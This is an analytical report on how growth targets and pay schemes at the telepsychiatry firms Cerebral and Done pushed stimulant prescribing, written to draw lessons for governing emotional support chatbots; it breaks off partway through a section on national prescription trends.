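# Lessons from telehealth prescribing scandals for governing emotional support chatbots

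## What were the telepsychiatry startups, and what are emotional support chatbots?

Telepsychiatry is psychiatry practiced by video, telephone or app. Doctors have worked this way on a small scale for decades. Between 2020 and 2022, a group of American startups began selling it to consumers by subscription. Two of them, Cerebral and Done, came under federal criminal investigation for how their clinicians prescribed stimulants. Cerebral settled with prosecutors in 2024. Done's founder, Ruthia He, was convicted at trial, and in July 2026 a federal judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

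An emotional support chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language and is used for comfort, company or help with mental health. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to produce fitting replies. Some companies build and sell chatbots specifically for this use, while others sell general-purpose chatbots that customers also use for emotional support.

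### From advertisement to monthly fee

A subscription telepsychiatry firm finds patients through advertising, much of it on social media. Someone who taps an advertisement fills in an online questionnaire about symptoms, pays, and books a video visit with a doctor or a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can prescribe, in some states only under a physician's supervision). The clinician sends any prescription to a pharmacy. The patient then pays monthly for as long as treatment lasts.

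Cerebral's version is better documented because the company admitted the details in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024). Patients subscribed to therapy, medication management, or both. First visits lasted 30 minutes and follow-ups lasted 15. Most clinicians were independent contractors who earned $35 to $45 a visit, and the company had no offices where they could see patients in person. MedCity News (2021) reported that weekly therapy sessions cost $259 a month.

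Done was narrower, advertising diagnosis, treatment and repeat prescriptions only for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Speeda Edge, a commercial database of startups, lists prices of $199 for the first appointment and $59 a month after that, though these may have changed over time. According to Hospitalogy (2024), a newsletter that relied on unnamed insiders, Done told customers that its intake form took about a minute.

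Done earned its money from the fee, while pharmacies dispensed the pills and insurers paid for many of them. A patient's value to the firm therefore depended on how many months they stayed, which the industry calls retention.

California and certain other states forbid business corporations to practise medicine or to employ doctors for that purpose. The Medical Board of California explains the rule as a way to keep unlicensed people from interfering with a physician's judgement. The rule applies to startups with outside investors, so they usually set up two entities, a structure patients rarely see. A licensed doctor owns a professional corporation, which is the medical practice, and a separate company, funded by the investors, supplies the practice with software, advertising and management. This arrangement is lawful where the doctors actually control the medical care.

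At Done, the company was Done Global, Inc., with Ruthia He as chief executive. The practice was Done Health, P.C., which the psychiatrist David Brody incorporated in August 2020. *A First-of-its-Kind Telemedicine Criminal Prosecution*, by the health lawyers Cody, Janos and Edgerton (2024), notes that Brody was its sole shareholder. Prosecutors considered the separation between company and practice a sham, and alleged in the indictment, *United States of America v. Ruthia He and David Brody* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), that He owned, controlled and operated all of Done.

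### ADHD, stimulants and the in-person rule

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) begins in childhood and involves lasting inattention, restlessness or impulsiveness severe enough to interfere with work, school or home life. No blood test or scan detects it. American clinicians diagnose it using the criteria in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. For a diagnosis, an adult must have at least five symptoms of inattention, or five of hyperactivity and impulsiveness. Several symptoms must have begun before age 12 and appear in more than one setting, and no other disorder may explain them better.

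Diagnosing ADHD in adults relies heavily on what the patient reports. Anxiety, depression and poor sleep can all look like ADHD, and clinicians need time to ask about them and rule them out. The criteria are also in some dispute. The Carlat Psychiatry Podcast (2026), a programme for practising psychiatrists, discussed whether the DSM-5 had loosened the adult definition too far.

The usual first treatment for ADHD is a stimulant, such as amphetamine (sold as Adderall), lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) or methylphenidate (Ritalin). These drugs help many patients, but other people take them to stay awake or get high. The Controlled Substances Act sorts controlled drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, the dependence they can cause and their accepted medical use. ADHD stimulants are in Schedule II, the strictest schedule from which clinicians can ordinarily prescribe.

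Federal law allows no refills on a Schedule II prescription, so a patient who stays on the drug needs a new prescription each time the supply runs out. Each "refill" from a telepsychiatry firm was therefore legally a new prescription with a clinician's name on it. This suited the firms commercially, because many patients take stimulants for years and need a prescriber at short intervals throughout.

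The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a federal police and licensing agency, oversees the system. A clinician must register with the DEA before prescribing any controlled substance, and generally needs a registration for each state where patients live. A prescription is valid only if the clinician issues it for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. Pharmacists also have a duty, and one who deliberately ignores strong signs that a prescription is illegitimate can be prosecuted along with the prescriber.

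In 2008 Congress added a further condition through the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act, which aimed to close down websites that sold controlled drugs to people no doctor had examined. The act is named after a teenager who died after taking painkillers he had bought online. With limited exceptions, it allows clinicians to prescribe a controlled substance over the internet only after at least one in-person medical evaluation. This made it very hard for a firm without clinics to build a national business prescribing stimulants.

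One of the act's exceptions covers public health emergencies. The Secretary of Health and Human Services declared one on January 31, 2020, because of COVID-19, and the DEA then let clinicians prescribe controlled substances without the in-person visit so that patients would not lose their treatment. Clinicians could prescribe stimulants this way only if the prescription served a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice, they saw and heard the patient by live two-way video, and they followed the applicable federal and state laws. These flexibilities remained in effect after the emergency ended.

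### Capital and growth

Cerebral launched in January 2020, weeks before the rules changed. It raised $127 million in June 2021 at a valuation of $1.2 billion, according to the private equity news service PE Insights. Less than six months later it raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4.8 billion, in a round led by SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, a large technology fund. This brought its total to $462 million in about two years. By then the company had more than 2,000 clinicians across all 50 states, and the gymnast Simone Biles was an investor and its "chief impact officer". Its chief executive, Kyle Robertson, said in Bloomberg News' *SoftBank Vision Fund 2 Backs Cerebral at $4.8 Billion Valuation* (2021) that the company was "growing incredibly rapidly because there's so much unmet need".

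Robertson had a point about the need, and ADHD treatment was only part of how Cerebral met it. The firm started with depression and anxiety, added ADHD in February 2021 and extended that service state by state. Over the years it sold subscriptions to hundreds of thousands of patients. Its valuation jumped in the same year as the ADHD launch, but the timing alone doesn't show how much the launch contributed.

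Newsome recounts in *ADHD Undone*, a 2026 podcast episode on the case, that Done's founder, Ruthia He, a former product designer at Facebook, had noticed how hard it was to get ADHD medication, which took insurance, an appointment and time off work. Done's finances are less clear. The episode's summary describes the company as venture-backed, but the only sum on public record appears to be a seed round of $985,136. Employbl's *Done Funding & Investors* lists that figure from automatically gathered data, and no second source confirms it.

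Done grew fast. Prosecutors alleged that it had no material revenue before the pandemic exceptions and took in more than $100 million after them. The IRS, which helped investigate the case, reported in the press release *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) that Done's leaders spent over $40 million on social media advertising and hoped for a valuation above $1 billion. It also reported that Done unlawfully distributed over 37 million Adderall pills.

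If the seed funding figure is roughly complete, subscribers' fees paid for most of that advertising. This is an inference from two numbers, one of them weak. If it is right, the two firms were under pressure to grow for different reasons. Cerebral's investors had already paid for rapid growth, while Done was trying to grow fast enough to attract investors.

### Three kinds of chatbot

There are no agreed terms for the chatbots. Researchers, clinicians, developers and patient advocates who met at Stanford University in June 2026 found no broad consensus on what counts as an AI mental health tool, or on where a wellness feature ends and a clinical function begins. Stanford HAI's summary of the meeting, *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), sorts the products into five groups, including software that helps human therapists with notes and training. This report divides the products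 that talk to the public into companion chatbots, therapy chatbots and general assistants.

Companion chatbots offer users a relationship with a character, who has a name and a manner and may play friend, lover or confidant. The design encourages users to return to the same character. Replika offers a single companion, while Character.AI let users invent characters and talk to those that others had made. According to *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a study for two American consumer groups, at the start of that year Character.AI had a free version and a paid tier, c.ai+, with better memory and no pop-up advertisements. The company reported more than 20 million monthly users, including those who came for role-play and entertainment. How many wanted emotional support is unknown.

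Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that nearly three quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, and that a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to their real friends. The first figure includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, so the second is harder to dismiss.

Companies that sell therapy chatbots promise help with a problem. Wysa, for example, offers AI support for emotional well-being but makes no medical claims, so it falls outside the American rules for medical devices. Ash, from the company Slingshot AI, runs on a language model that its makers developed for mental health care. Stanford HAI puts the two in separate categories because products like Ash usually go through some clinical testing, though their quality varies. The companies earn money from subscriptions and from employers,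 insurers or health services that buy access for their members. Of the groups of emotional support chatbots, therapy chatbots come with the promise most like Cerebral's, and they also seem to be the smallest group. Hengesbach and Winters give no count of their users, but they judge that most people who seek support from a chatbot use widely available systems that weren't designed for it.

The chatbots people use for emotional support are mainly general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers promise help with almost anything, offer a free version to attract users, and charge a subscription for heavier use. Emotional support is one use among many and has no separate price. These chatbots have far more users than the telepsychiatry startups did. Hengesbach and Winters, writing in January 2026, put ChatGPT alone at more than 800 million weekly users. They also cite the UK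 government's AI Security Institute, which reported that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support, most often a general-purpose chatbot. A *Washington Post* analysis of tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations found that emotional exchanges were common, but those conversations were publicly available and may not be typical of private ones.

All these figures appeared in January 2026 and rest mostly on 2025 data, and the market changes quickly. They support little more than a rough ordering, with general assistants far ahead.

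The boundaries between these kinds of chatbot are also blurry. Anyone can ask a general assistant to play a therapist, and companies host ready-made versions. Stanford HAI lists a "CounselorGPT" within ChatGPT and a "My Therapist" in Meta's AI Studio, and counts both as companions. Character.AI's terms forbade characters that give medical advice, yet Hengesbach and Winters easily found popular ones that presented themselves as therapists and psychiatrists. A rule based on what a company promises about its product will miss much of how people use it.

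### The question in the comparison

Cerebral and Done sold monthly subscriptions for help with mental health. Chatbot companies also sell this help by monthly subscription, or offer it free and make money from users' attention. Many users are unwell. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users each week show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or another mental health emergency in their conversations.

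Telepsychiatry startups and emotional support chatbots both came under rules written for other problems. Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act to stop rogue online pharmacies, and the DEA relaxed it to keep patients in treatment during an epidemic. Professional licensing was designed for human therapists. Whether medical-device law applies to a product depends largely on what its maker claims it does, and a company can choose not to make medical claims.

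The participants at Stanford saw a conflict between business models that maximise engagement and a healthy relationship with a chatbot, and they cited social media as the precedent. The parallel with telepsychiatry is this author's inference, and it has an obvious weakness. At Cerebral and Done, a licensed clinician who could lose their registration stood between the company's targets and the patient, and a pharmacist could refuse to fill a prescription. A chatbot's user deals with the company's product directly, with no clinician or pharmacist in between. Whether the commercial pressure that distorted prescribing also affects a chatbot's conversation, and whether any of the remedies would work for chatbots, depends first on how that pressure reached the clinicians.

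## How did growth targets turn into prescriptions at Cerebral and Done?

Cerebral managed its staff through "Objectives and Key Results" (OKRs), a method common among technology companies. Executives set a target for a chosen measure and make a named employee responsible for reaching it. From January 2020, Cerebral tracked how long patients kept their subscriptions, how quickly clinicians left, and how often clinicians prescribed drugs. It reviewed these figures monthly. The chief executive marked the most important ones "Tier 1", and employees' results on these could affect their pay.

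Most of the evidence about this system comes from the Statement of Facts that Cerebral accepted in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice to avoid prosecution. Cerebral had little reason to defend its former chief executive, whom it had already dismissed and who was not a party to the agreement. But much of the statement quotes the company's own messages and reports figures from its own data, so the numbers are probably more reliable than the account of anyone's motives.

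### The 95% target

Cerebral's Initial Visit Rx Rate was the share of patients on its medication plans who were prescribed any drug, controlled or not, after their first 30-minute visit. The calculation included every first visit on those plans, regardless of the patient's diagnosis or whether medication suited them. Cerebral's leaders discussed refining the metric but had not done so by the time the chief executive left.

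In May 2021 Cerebral's chief executive learned that the company's prescribing rate had slipped from about 95% in January to 91% in March. He believed that patients who got prescriptions stayed longer, and he told his staff to bring the rate back up to 95%. He called this the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY" and made the chief medical officer and two clinical managers responsible for it. Cerebral did not consult anyone on its clinical advisory board, which included several experts in psychology and psychiatry, before starting the campaign. Some leaders knew that no medical or scientific literature supported the 95% target.

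Who was given a prescribing target mattered as much as the number. Cerebral's clinicians answered to clinical managers, who answered to associate medical directors, who had a link to the chief medical officer. These people supervised the quality of care. A clinician who felt that the business was pushing them to prescribe would normally have complained to one of them, and some of them now had a prescribing target of their own.

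In July 2021 the chief medical officer and three managers held what the company called "data discovery calls" with 45 clinicians. The stated purpose was to find out why their prescribing rates varied. According to notes prepared for the calls, the callers were also to tell each clinician where they ranked, for instance "at the very top" or "in the bottom third", and to say that the vast majority of Cerebral's patients could benefit from a drug and that patients who received one had better outcomes. The notes gave 90–95% as the optimal rate and added that it was "not supposed to be 100%".

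That same month the chief medical officer told two colleagues that clinicians could have good reasons not to prescribe at a first visit. A patient might not be ready for medication, might want time to think, or might be seeking drugs. So at least some of the people running the campaign understood that a low prescribing rate could reflect careful practice. Some also understood that the target could lead clinicians to prescribe drugs patients didn't need.

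The rate kept falling anyway, to about 83% in December 2021. In January 2022 the leaders discussed stronger measures, including praise for "good performers", "muted feedback" for everyone else, retraining, disciplinary flags and dismissal. They adopted several. Cerebral put each clinician's rate into a monthly report, then removed it after one month. It also told supervisors to ask any clinician who had left more than 20% of new patients without a prescription whether there was a valid clinical reason. If there wasn't, the supervisor could issue a flag or strike. Since the company-wide rate was about 83%, a clinician only slightly below average could expect this conversation.

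From January 2022, Cerebral's clinical managers and associate medical directors could earn sliding-scale bonuses for raising the prescribing rate among the clinicians they supervised. The sums were small in practice. Two associate directors received $1,500 each, and in May 2022 Cerebral reissued both payments on other grounds. Clinicians got nothing from this scheme, but their managers had a financial reason to bring up their prescribing with them.

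### Why the rate fell

The campaign failed by its own standard, because the rate did not improve after December 2021. This does not fit easily with a simple account in which executives set a target and clinicians obey.

In January 2021, before the campaign began and before Cerebral treated ADHD, about 95% of patients left their first visit with a prescription. Something else must have caused the high rate, most likely that patients had already chosen a medication plan. People who pay for such a plan mostly want medication, and many people with depression or anxiety can reasonably take it.

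The decline began around when Cerebral launched its ADHD service, in February 2021. Perhaps the service attracted more people whose requests for stimulants clinicians turned down. This would fit internal messages from August 2021, in which clinicians reported seeing many patients who were "questionable as to whether they actually have ADHD", and said that some became "very angry" when they didn't get a stimulant. But this explanation is an inference from the timing. The company was also hiring quickly and expanding into new states, and the rate might have fallen further without the pressure.

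Clinicians also objected openly. Some asked whether others might see the metric as "pill pushing", and Cerebral's leaders wrote that they "had to step back" from enforcement because of the reaction. The leaders also conceded that they had no clear evidence linking a low score to poor care. The company depended on its clinicians and was tracking how many left, so their objections had some influence.

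### The stimulant metric

Cerebral's other campaign concerned only ADHD. In October 2021 its leaders compared retention among patients who had ADHD and no other disorder. Retention was about 5–8% better among those taking a controlled drug than among those taking a non-controlled one, a difference the chief executive called "very significant".

He also made a medical argument. Stimulants are a first-line treatment for most adults with ADHD, and he wrote that the company should not shy away from giving patients the standard treatment when they would stick to it. This was reasonable, since a conscientious medical director might well ask why nearly half of a clinic's ADHD patients were not getting the usual first treatment. A patient who stays because a drug is working is also a success for the clinic, whatever its motives.

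Cerebral concluded too much from this. A treatment can suit most patients without suiting nearly all of them. Some have heart disease or a history of addiction, and some would rather not take a stimulant. Others may not have ADHD at all, which is hard to rule out in a 30-minute video call. The retention figure couldn't show how many patients a stimulant suited, because Cerebral had not run an experiment. Patients who came for a stimulant had an obvious reason to stay if they got one and to leave if they didn't. The data couldn't distinguish a patient who was getting better from one who had found a convenient supply.

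Cerebral began tracking its "ADHD Stimulant Rx" metric, the percentage of patients with ADHD and no comorbidity who had a stimulant prescription. In November 2021 it was 52.7% of 2,128 patients. Company leaders then drew up a "Clinical Quality Improvement Plan" to raise it from 50% to 70% within two months, and eventually to "near 100%". The chief executive tasked the chief medical officer with reaching 100%.

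Cerebral relied mainly on email. For a period, it wrote to clinicians every two weeks about their "ADHD quality care metrics" and listed patients whose treatment "may not be optimized". In practice, these were patients with ADHD who had no comorbidity and were not on a stimulant. Cerebral asked clinicians to review each chart and consider changing the treatment at the next visit. Between December 2021 and February 2022, it sent these emails to more than 500 clinicians and flagged more than 1,700 charts.

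In February 2022 the leaders checked the results. Clinicians had "addressed" 30% of the 800 patients flagged over one month. The company took this to mean that 240 patients had received medication they would not otherwise have had.

That count may be too high. Clinicians emailed about a flagged chart could either switch the patient to a first-line drug or amend the diagnostic codes so that the record better justified the existing treatment. If the company counted corrected codes as "addressed", some of the 240 got no new prescription. Some clinicians would also have switched a patient without prompting, and Cerebral had no comparison group to show how many. Even if the true count is much lower, this is the most direct evidence in the two cases that a company's data changed what individual patients took.

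The emails probably worked when the calls about the Initial Visit Rx Rate had not because clinicians recognised that the calls were about a company-wide quota. An email about a particular patient, with a diagnosis on file and a standard treatment missing, looked like an ordinary clinical reminder. It may have been a useful one for some patients, but Cerebral's admissions do not show how many of the 240 were better off.

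The option to change the codes also made the metric unreliable, regardless of any pressure to prescribe, because adding a second diagnosis to a patient's chart removed that patient from the calculation. Cerebral had 1,121 patients on a stimulant and could have reached 70% by reclassifying about 527 of the patients who weren't, without writing any new prescriptions.

### What the extra prescriptions were worth

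In November 2021, 52.7% of 2,128 Cerebral patients, or about 1,121 people, had a stimulant prescription. Raising that share to 70% would have given Cerebral about 368 more patients with prescriptions, for a total of about 1,490.

The number of extra subscribers those 368 prescriptions would keep depends on what "5–8%" means. If it means percentage points, five to eight of every 100 patients moved to a stimulant would stay when they would otherwise have left. This assumes that the drug causes the whole difference and that newly treated patients respond like those already on a stimulant. Under these assumptions, the same arithmetic applies to the 100% goal and the 240 patients from the emails.

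| Change | More patients on a stimulant | Subscribers kept at 5 points | Subscribers kept at 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.7% to 70% | 368 | 18 | 29 |
| 52.7% to 100% | 1,007 | 50 | 81 |
| The 240 patients counted after the emails | 240 | 12 | 19 |

These estimates are generous. If the company meant a relative improvement, the gain is smaller. With a retention rate of 60%, for example, a relative gain of 5–8% is 3 to 4.8 percentage points, so the 368 prescriptions would retain about 11 to 18 subscribers. The period over which Cerebral measured retention is also unclear.

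On the generous reading, Cerebral needed to prescribe a Schedule II drug to between 12 and 20 more people to keep one extra subscriber. The others would have stayed or left whether or not they got the drug.

Cerebral's financial gain from prescribing stimulants seems small for a company valued at $4.8 billion. Prosecutors based its forfeiture of $3,652,000 on the extra revenue from ADHD patients who received stimulants, which is less than 1% of the $462 million that investors had put in. Cerebral may have pursued the prescriptions because it expected better retention to be worth more as it grew. In a fast-growing subscription business, a small improvement in retention adds revenue from every new group of patients, and investors pay close attention to how long customers stay.

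Cost probably mattered as well, because even a small gain could make the effort worthwhile for the company. An automated email costs almost nothing to send, and Cerebral paid its clinicians for the follow-up visit whatever they prescribed. Most of the harm from an unsuitable stimulant fell on the patient.

### Payments, hiring and duplicate accounts

Cerebral ordinarily paid clinicians $35 to $45 a visit whether or not they prescribed anything, but several additional payments favoured controlled drugs.

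Before prescribing a controlled substance, clinicians check a state database of the controlled drugs the patient has already received, and from whom. Cerebral paid clinicians $10 for this check whenever they prescribed or renewed a stimulant for ADHD, however long the check took. This added between 22% and 29% to the fee for a visit. Until May 2022 the company paid for checks only when the patient had an ADHD diagnosis. Its leaders recognised that outsiders could see this as "incentivizing prescribers to diagnose clients with ADHD".

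According to Cerebral, it paid clinicians for a safety check when they wrote a prescription. There is a case for paying for the check, since it takes time and clinicians might otherwise skip it. But Cerebral could have paid for every check, including those that ended with the clinician refusing to prescribe.

The payments to "Out of Office R.N.s" are harder to defend. These staff made sure patients got their prescriptions when their usual clinician was away or had left the company. Cerebral paid them $10 for each prescription for an ordinary drug and $25 for each one for a controlled drug. A controlled drug may call for more care, which could justify a higher fee for reviewing the request, but Cerebral paid for the prescription rather than the review.

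Between about August and December 2021, the company also offered $900 to nurse practitioners who obtained a DEA registration in certain states and then completed roughly 100 to 300 first appointments with people who said they had ADHD. This was a weak incentive, at $3 to $9 per appointment, and few nurse practitioners, if any, met the conditions.

Growth also weakened Cerebral's checks on whom it hired. To keep up with demand in the autumn of 2021, the company removed steps from its hiring process at the chief executive's direction. The share of applicants it rejected for lack of experience dropped from 6–8% to about 1%. Some leaders acknowledged that this lowered the quality of its clinicians, and the company restored its standards in early 2022. New and inexperienced clinicians were presumably less able to resist a manager's suggestions, though no one seems to have compared their prescribing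 with that of longer-serving colleagues.

Cerebral also had thousands of duplicate patient accounts. An employee warned that people were using them to get several prescriptions from clinicians who couldn't see one another's records. The leaders agreed that the company needed to prevent this, but did not fully deal with it until at least early 2022. At least one patient obtained stimulants from several Cerebral clinicians after the company had flagged that person for misusing them.

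Until 2022, a patient whose clinician had refused to prescribe a controlled drug could ask for a different clinician and try again, without opening a second account. Patients have good reasons to change doctors, and forbidding it would have made the service worse, but each refusal was less effective when the patient could move to a more lenient clinician. Clinicians who resisted the company's targets could protect their own prescribing records more easily than they could protect the patient.

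Cerebral's advertisements influenced who came to the company and what they expected before they saw a clinician. Some featured dancing pill bottles. Others linked undiagnosed ADHD in young women to overeating and binge eating, though some of the leaders understood that this link had no clinical or scientific basis. Clinicians complained that they were "solely dependent on what the patient is telling us" for the diagnosis. An advertisement that teaches people to see their habits as symptoms can therefore affect the diagnosis, even if the clinician asks the right questions and the patient answers honestly. It is unknown how often this happened at Cerebral.

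In March 2022, several of Cerebral's leaders wrote to the chief executive that clinical quality and ethics "are not factored into decisions and are not valued", and that neither appeared in the OKRs. They also warned that Cerebral could lose staff and its contracts with insurers because of press coverage of a "growth at all costs" mentality. Cerebral dismissed the chief executive on May 18, 2022 and promoted the chief medical officer, to whom he had assigned both prescribing targets. The company then stopped using the Initial Visit Rx Rate. It had stopped using the stimulant metric entirely by October, according to the Justice Department's November 2024 press release, *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*.

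### How Done reduced the visit

The public evidence on Done comes mainly from prosecutors. It consists of the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) and the summaries of trial evidence that federal agencies issued after the verdict and sentencing. The jury's guilty verdicts support the central allegations, but the jury didn't rule on every detail in the agencies' press releases, and the agencies naturally chose the most damaging material.

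Done needed patients to stay long enough to recover what it spent on advertising. The company spent more than $40 million on social media advertising, and *ADHD Startup's Founder Is Found Guilty of Conspiracy in Adderall Case* (Winkler, 2025) put the number of patients at more than 100,000, which works out to around $400 per patient. At Done's listed prices of $199 up front and then $59 a month, a patient had to stay between three and four months to cover the advertising, without counting what Done paid clinicians. This is a rough estimate because both totals are minimums.

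Done paid for advertisements next to search terms used by people looking for Adderall without a legal prescription, according to the DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution*, released the day after the verdict in November 2025. On social media, it also tried to persuade people struggling with the lack of structure during the pandemic that they had ADHD.

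New patients then filled in the one-minute form. Newsome says it is a six-question version of a standard adult ADHD scale, and calls the scale controversial because it emphasises things most people struggle with at times, such as procrastination and forgotten appointments. A short questionnaire can be a sensible first step if a proper examination follows. Done told outsiders that its form screened out people unlikely to have ADHD, and that this let its clinicians diagnose accurately in less time. The indictment alleged that these people could still book an appointment.

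Done limited first appointments to less than half the length of a typical psychiatric examination, which the DEA's summary describes as part of an effort to place "hard limits" on clinicians' discretion. Ruthia He, who had no medical training, had the final say over clinical practices. Prosecutors also alleged that the company restricted the information available to clinicians and told them to prescribe stimulants even to patients who didn't qualify.

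### Paying for prescriptions and not for care

According to the Justice Department, after a patient's first appointment Done paid clinicians solely by "patient load", the number of patients for whom they wrote prescriptions each month. It paid nothing for later consultations and did not require them. Ruthia He wrote that the aim was to "use the comp structure to dis-encourage follow-up".

Clinicians earned nothing for the time they spent talking with existing patients, and stopping a patient's drug reduced their income the next month. Signing another prescription took seconds and kept the money coming in.

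Some Done clinicians earned up to $60,000 a month this way, though that figure is a poor guide to what most of them made. No one could have earned that much under Cerebral's basic rates. It would have taken at least 1,333 visits in a month, or 333 hours of work even if every visit was a 15-minute follow-up. Paying per visit limits earnings because visits take time, and the limit under Done's system was much higher.

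Each month, Done's "auto-refill" feature generated a message that the patient wanted more medication, and a clinician approved it. Each approval was legally a new prescription and should have reflected a new medical decision. But according to the IRS's account of the trial evidence, some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescriptions continued while patients were in hospital under involuntary psychiatric holds, and in some cases after they had died.

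Done's pay system discouraged clinicians from reading automatic refill requests, checking the record, or contacting patients when something had changed. With those checks, automatic requests are a sensible tool, because a patient doing well on a stable dose doesn't need a long consultation every month, and a reminder can prevent a dangerous or miserable gap in treatment.

David Brody, the psychiatrist who served as Done's clinical president, prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 people whom he had never evaluated and whose records he had not reviewed. He said a refill took him only 30 seconds.

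That works out to about 60 pills a person, a two-month supply at one pill a day or a one-month supply at two. Brody probably signed only one or a few prescriptions for most of these patients. This would fit the "bridge prescription" policy described in the indictment, under which Done moved patients to clinicians who had never met them but continued their prescriptions. At 30 seconds per prescription, signing one for each of the 6,559 patients would have taken him about 55 hours.

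### What happened to clinicians who refused

Done refused to hire, or fired, clinicians who would not take part. The Justice Department also alleged that Done looked for clinicians who weren't very concerned about drug-seeking patients. Selecting clinicians this way can reduce the need to pressure them later. If the people most likely to object never join or soon leave, those who remain will seem to agree with the company.

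Clinicians who stayed had few ways to refuse to prescribe. Done offered a second opinion to patients who complained that they had been denied Adderall. It also forbade clinicians to discharge patients, even when relatives had repeatedly warned the company that a patient was seriously ill. When one clinician worried about the law, Brody told her to prescribe "no matter what" and not to worry about going to jail. Ruthia He told staff who raised concerns that she would buy a luxury car for the first person arrested. She may have been joking, but staff would have had reason to think the company was unlikely to take complaints seriously.

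The DEA describes Done's approach as "customer-first", with a goal of higher approval ratings than the country's best-rated retailers. Psychiatric patients have often had reason to complain of poor service, but a good clinician sometimes has to disappoint a patient who wants a particular drug. A company that treats every disappointed patient as a service failure will press its staff to avoid disappointing them.

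Winkler reports that Done defended itself by saying it was a technology platform connecting patients with medical professionals who used their own clinical judgement. Some of them may well have done so, but *Wall Street Journal* articles between 2022 and 2024 described Done clinicians who felt pressured to prescribe stimulants, and others who wrote prescriptions much faster than a thorough evaluation would normally allow. The defence is weakest on renewals, because a clinician who has not spoken to the patient or read the record has very little on which to base a judgement.

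Many patients could not easily have afforded both the subscription and the drug, so Done had an interest in getting insurers to pay for the drug. It falsely told insurers that it followed the DSM-5, used urine drug tests, and had already tried other medicines without success, all things a careful clinic might do. Prosecutors also alleged that Done offered few if any treatments besides stimulants, according to the Justice Department's December 2025 press release, *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*.

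### Steering clinicians and bypassing them

On paper, Cerebral allowed 30 minutes for a first appointment and Done allowed less, and neither is long for an adult ADHD assessment. The firms differed more on follow-up care. Cerebral required follow-up visits for ADHD patients and paid clinicians to hold them, while Done neither required nor paid for them.

Cerebral mostly kept the examination but tried to influence its outcome by ranking clinicians, speaking to those who prescribed less, and flagging the charts of patients without a stimulant. Its clinicians could still refuse to prescribe, and many did. In November 2021, nearly half of the ADHD patients in the stimulant metric had no stimulant, and in December about 17% of new medication patients left their first visit without a prescription. The prosecutors' releases on Done contain no comparable rates.

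Done largely removed the examination after the first visit. It paid clinicians to renew prescriptions without examining the patient, so it had less need to persuade them about the patient's treatment each month.

The two companies' methods partly overlapped. Cerebral's out-of-office staff earned more for prescribing a controlled drug than an ordinary one, an arrangement close to Done's. Done also steered its clinicians, often more crudely than Cerebral did.

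Cerebral's method is harder to recognise from inside a company than Done's, because nobody had to order an improper prescription. A manager asking about a low prescribing rate, or a clinician reopening a flagged chart, could believe that patients were missing out on treatment, and sometimes they were. The problem was visible in Cerebral's targets, which covered how many patients got drugs and how long they stayed but, as its own leaders complained, not clinical quality.

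Done's method was easier to recognise than Cerebral's, and Done's clinical leaders repeatedly warned of legal consequences. It was also harder for an individual clinician to resist, because patients often had no appointments after the first visit. A doctor at Cerebral who doubted that a patient had ADHD could say so at the next appointment.

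## Who was harmed, who was helped, and what happened when the service stopped?

Most of what is known about injured patients concerns Done, because Ruthia He and David Brody went to trial and families gave evidence in court. Cerebral settled, and the facts it admitted are mostly about targets and prescriptions. It admitted that one patient kept getting stimulants after the company had flagged that person for misuse, but it did not say how many patients were harmed.

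### The families who warned Done

Three mothers told the jury how they had tried to get Done to stop prescribing to their children, according to the DEA's *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2026). Done treated people aged 18 and over, so the children were presumably adults. Done kept prescribing even though relatives repeatedly told the company about bipolar disorder, psychosis brought on by Adderall, and other conditions that a stimulant can worsen.

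Stimulants can occasionally trigger psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations. A study led by psychiatrist Lauren Moran found that people taking high doses of Adderall had more than five times the usual risk of psychosis or mania (The Manila Times, *High doses of Adderall linked with heightened risk of psychosis and mania*, 2024). These reactions are rare, so most patients on high doses never have one. A clinician who hears that a patient has become psychotic would normally reconsider the drug, but Done's automatic refills let clinicians renew it without asking how the patient was doing.

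The refills issued after patients had died are evidence that nobody checked on the patients, but they don't show that the drug caused the deaths. *Telehealth stimulant conviction* (2025), by the Pittsburgh psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca, mentions "one reported death" among patients associated with Done but doesn't give its cause. If a pharmacy filled a prescription for someone who had died, another person may have taken or sold the pills, but how often this happened is unknown.

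Prosecutors called three families to show that Done had ignored warnings. A few clear cases are enough for that purpose, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the company's more than 100,000 patients became ill. DEA officials also blamed Done for fuelling addiction and for the diversion of millions of pills, but they did not explain in their statement how the diverted pills were counted or say how many patients became addicted.

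### National prescriptions and the shortage

If the startups changed how Americans use stimulants, the change might appear in national figures. *Trends in Stimulant Prescription Fills Among Commercially Insured Children and Adults* (Danielson, Bohm and colleagues, 2023) uses insurance claims to measure the share of people with employer health plans who filled at least one stimulant prescription in a year. The study, done for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that this share rose from 3.6% in 2016 to 4.1% in 2021, with more than half of the increase in the final year. In that year, the share rose from 5.2% to 6.2% among women aged 20 to 24 and fell slightly among boys under 15.

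Young adults were the most likely to see the startups' advertisements, so the firms may have contributed to the pattern, but other changes could also explain it. Stimulant use among adults over 25 was already growing before 2020, the pandemic worsened many people's mental health, and doctors had begun to recognise ADHD in women whom they might once have missed. The CDC researchers could not separate these causes because their data left out drugs that patients paid for themselves and did not show whether a prescription followed a video visit.

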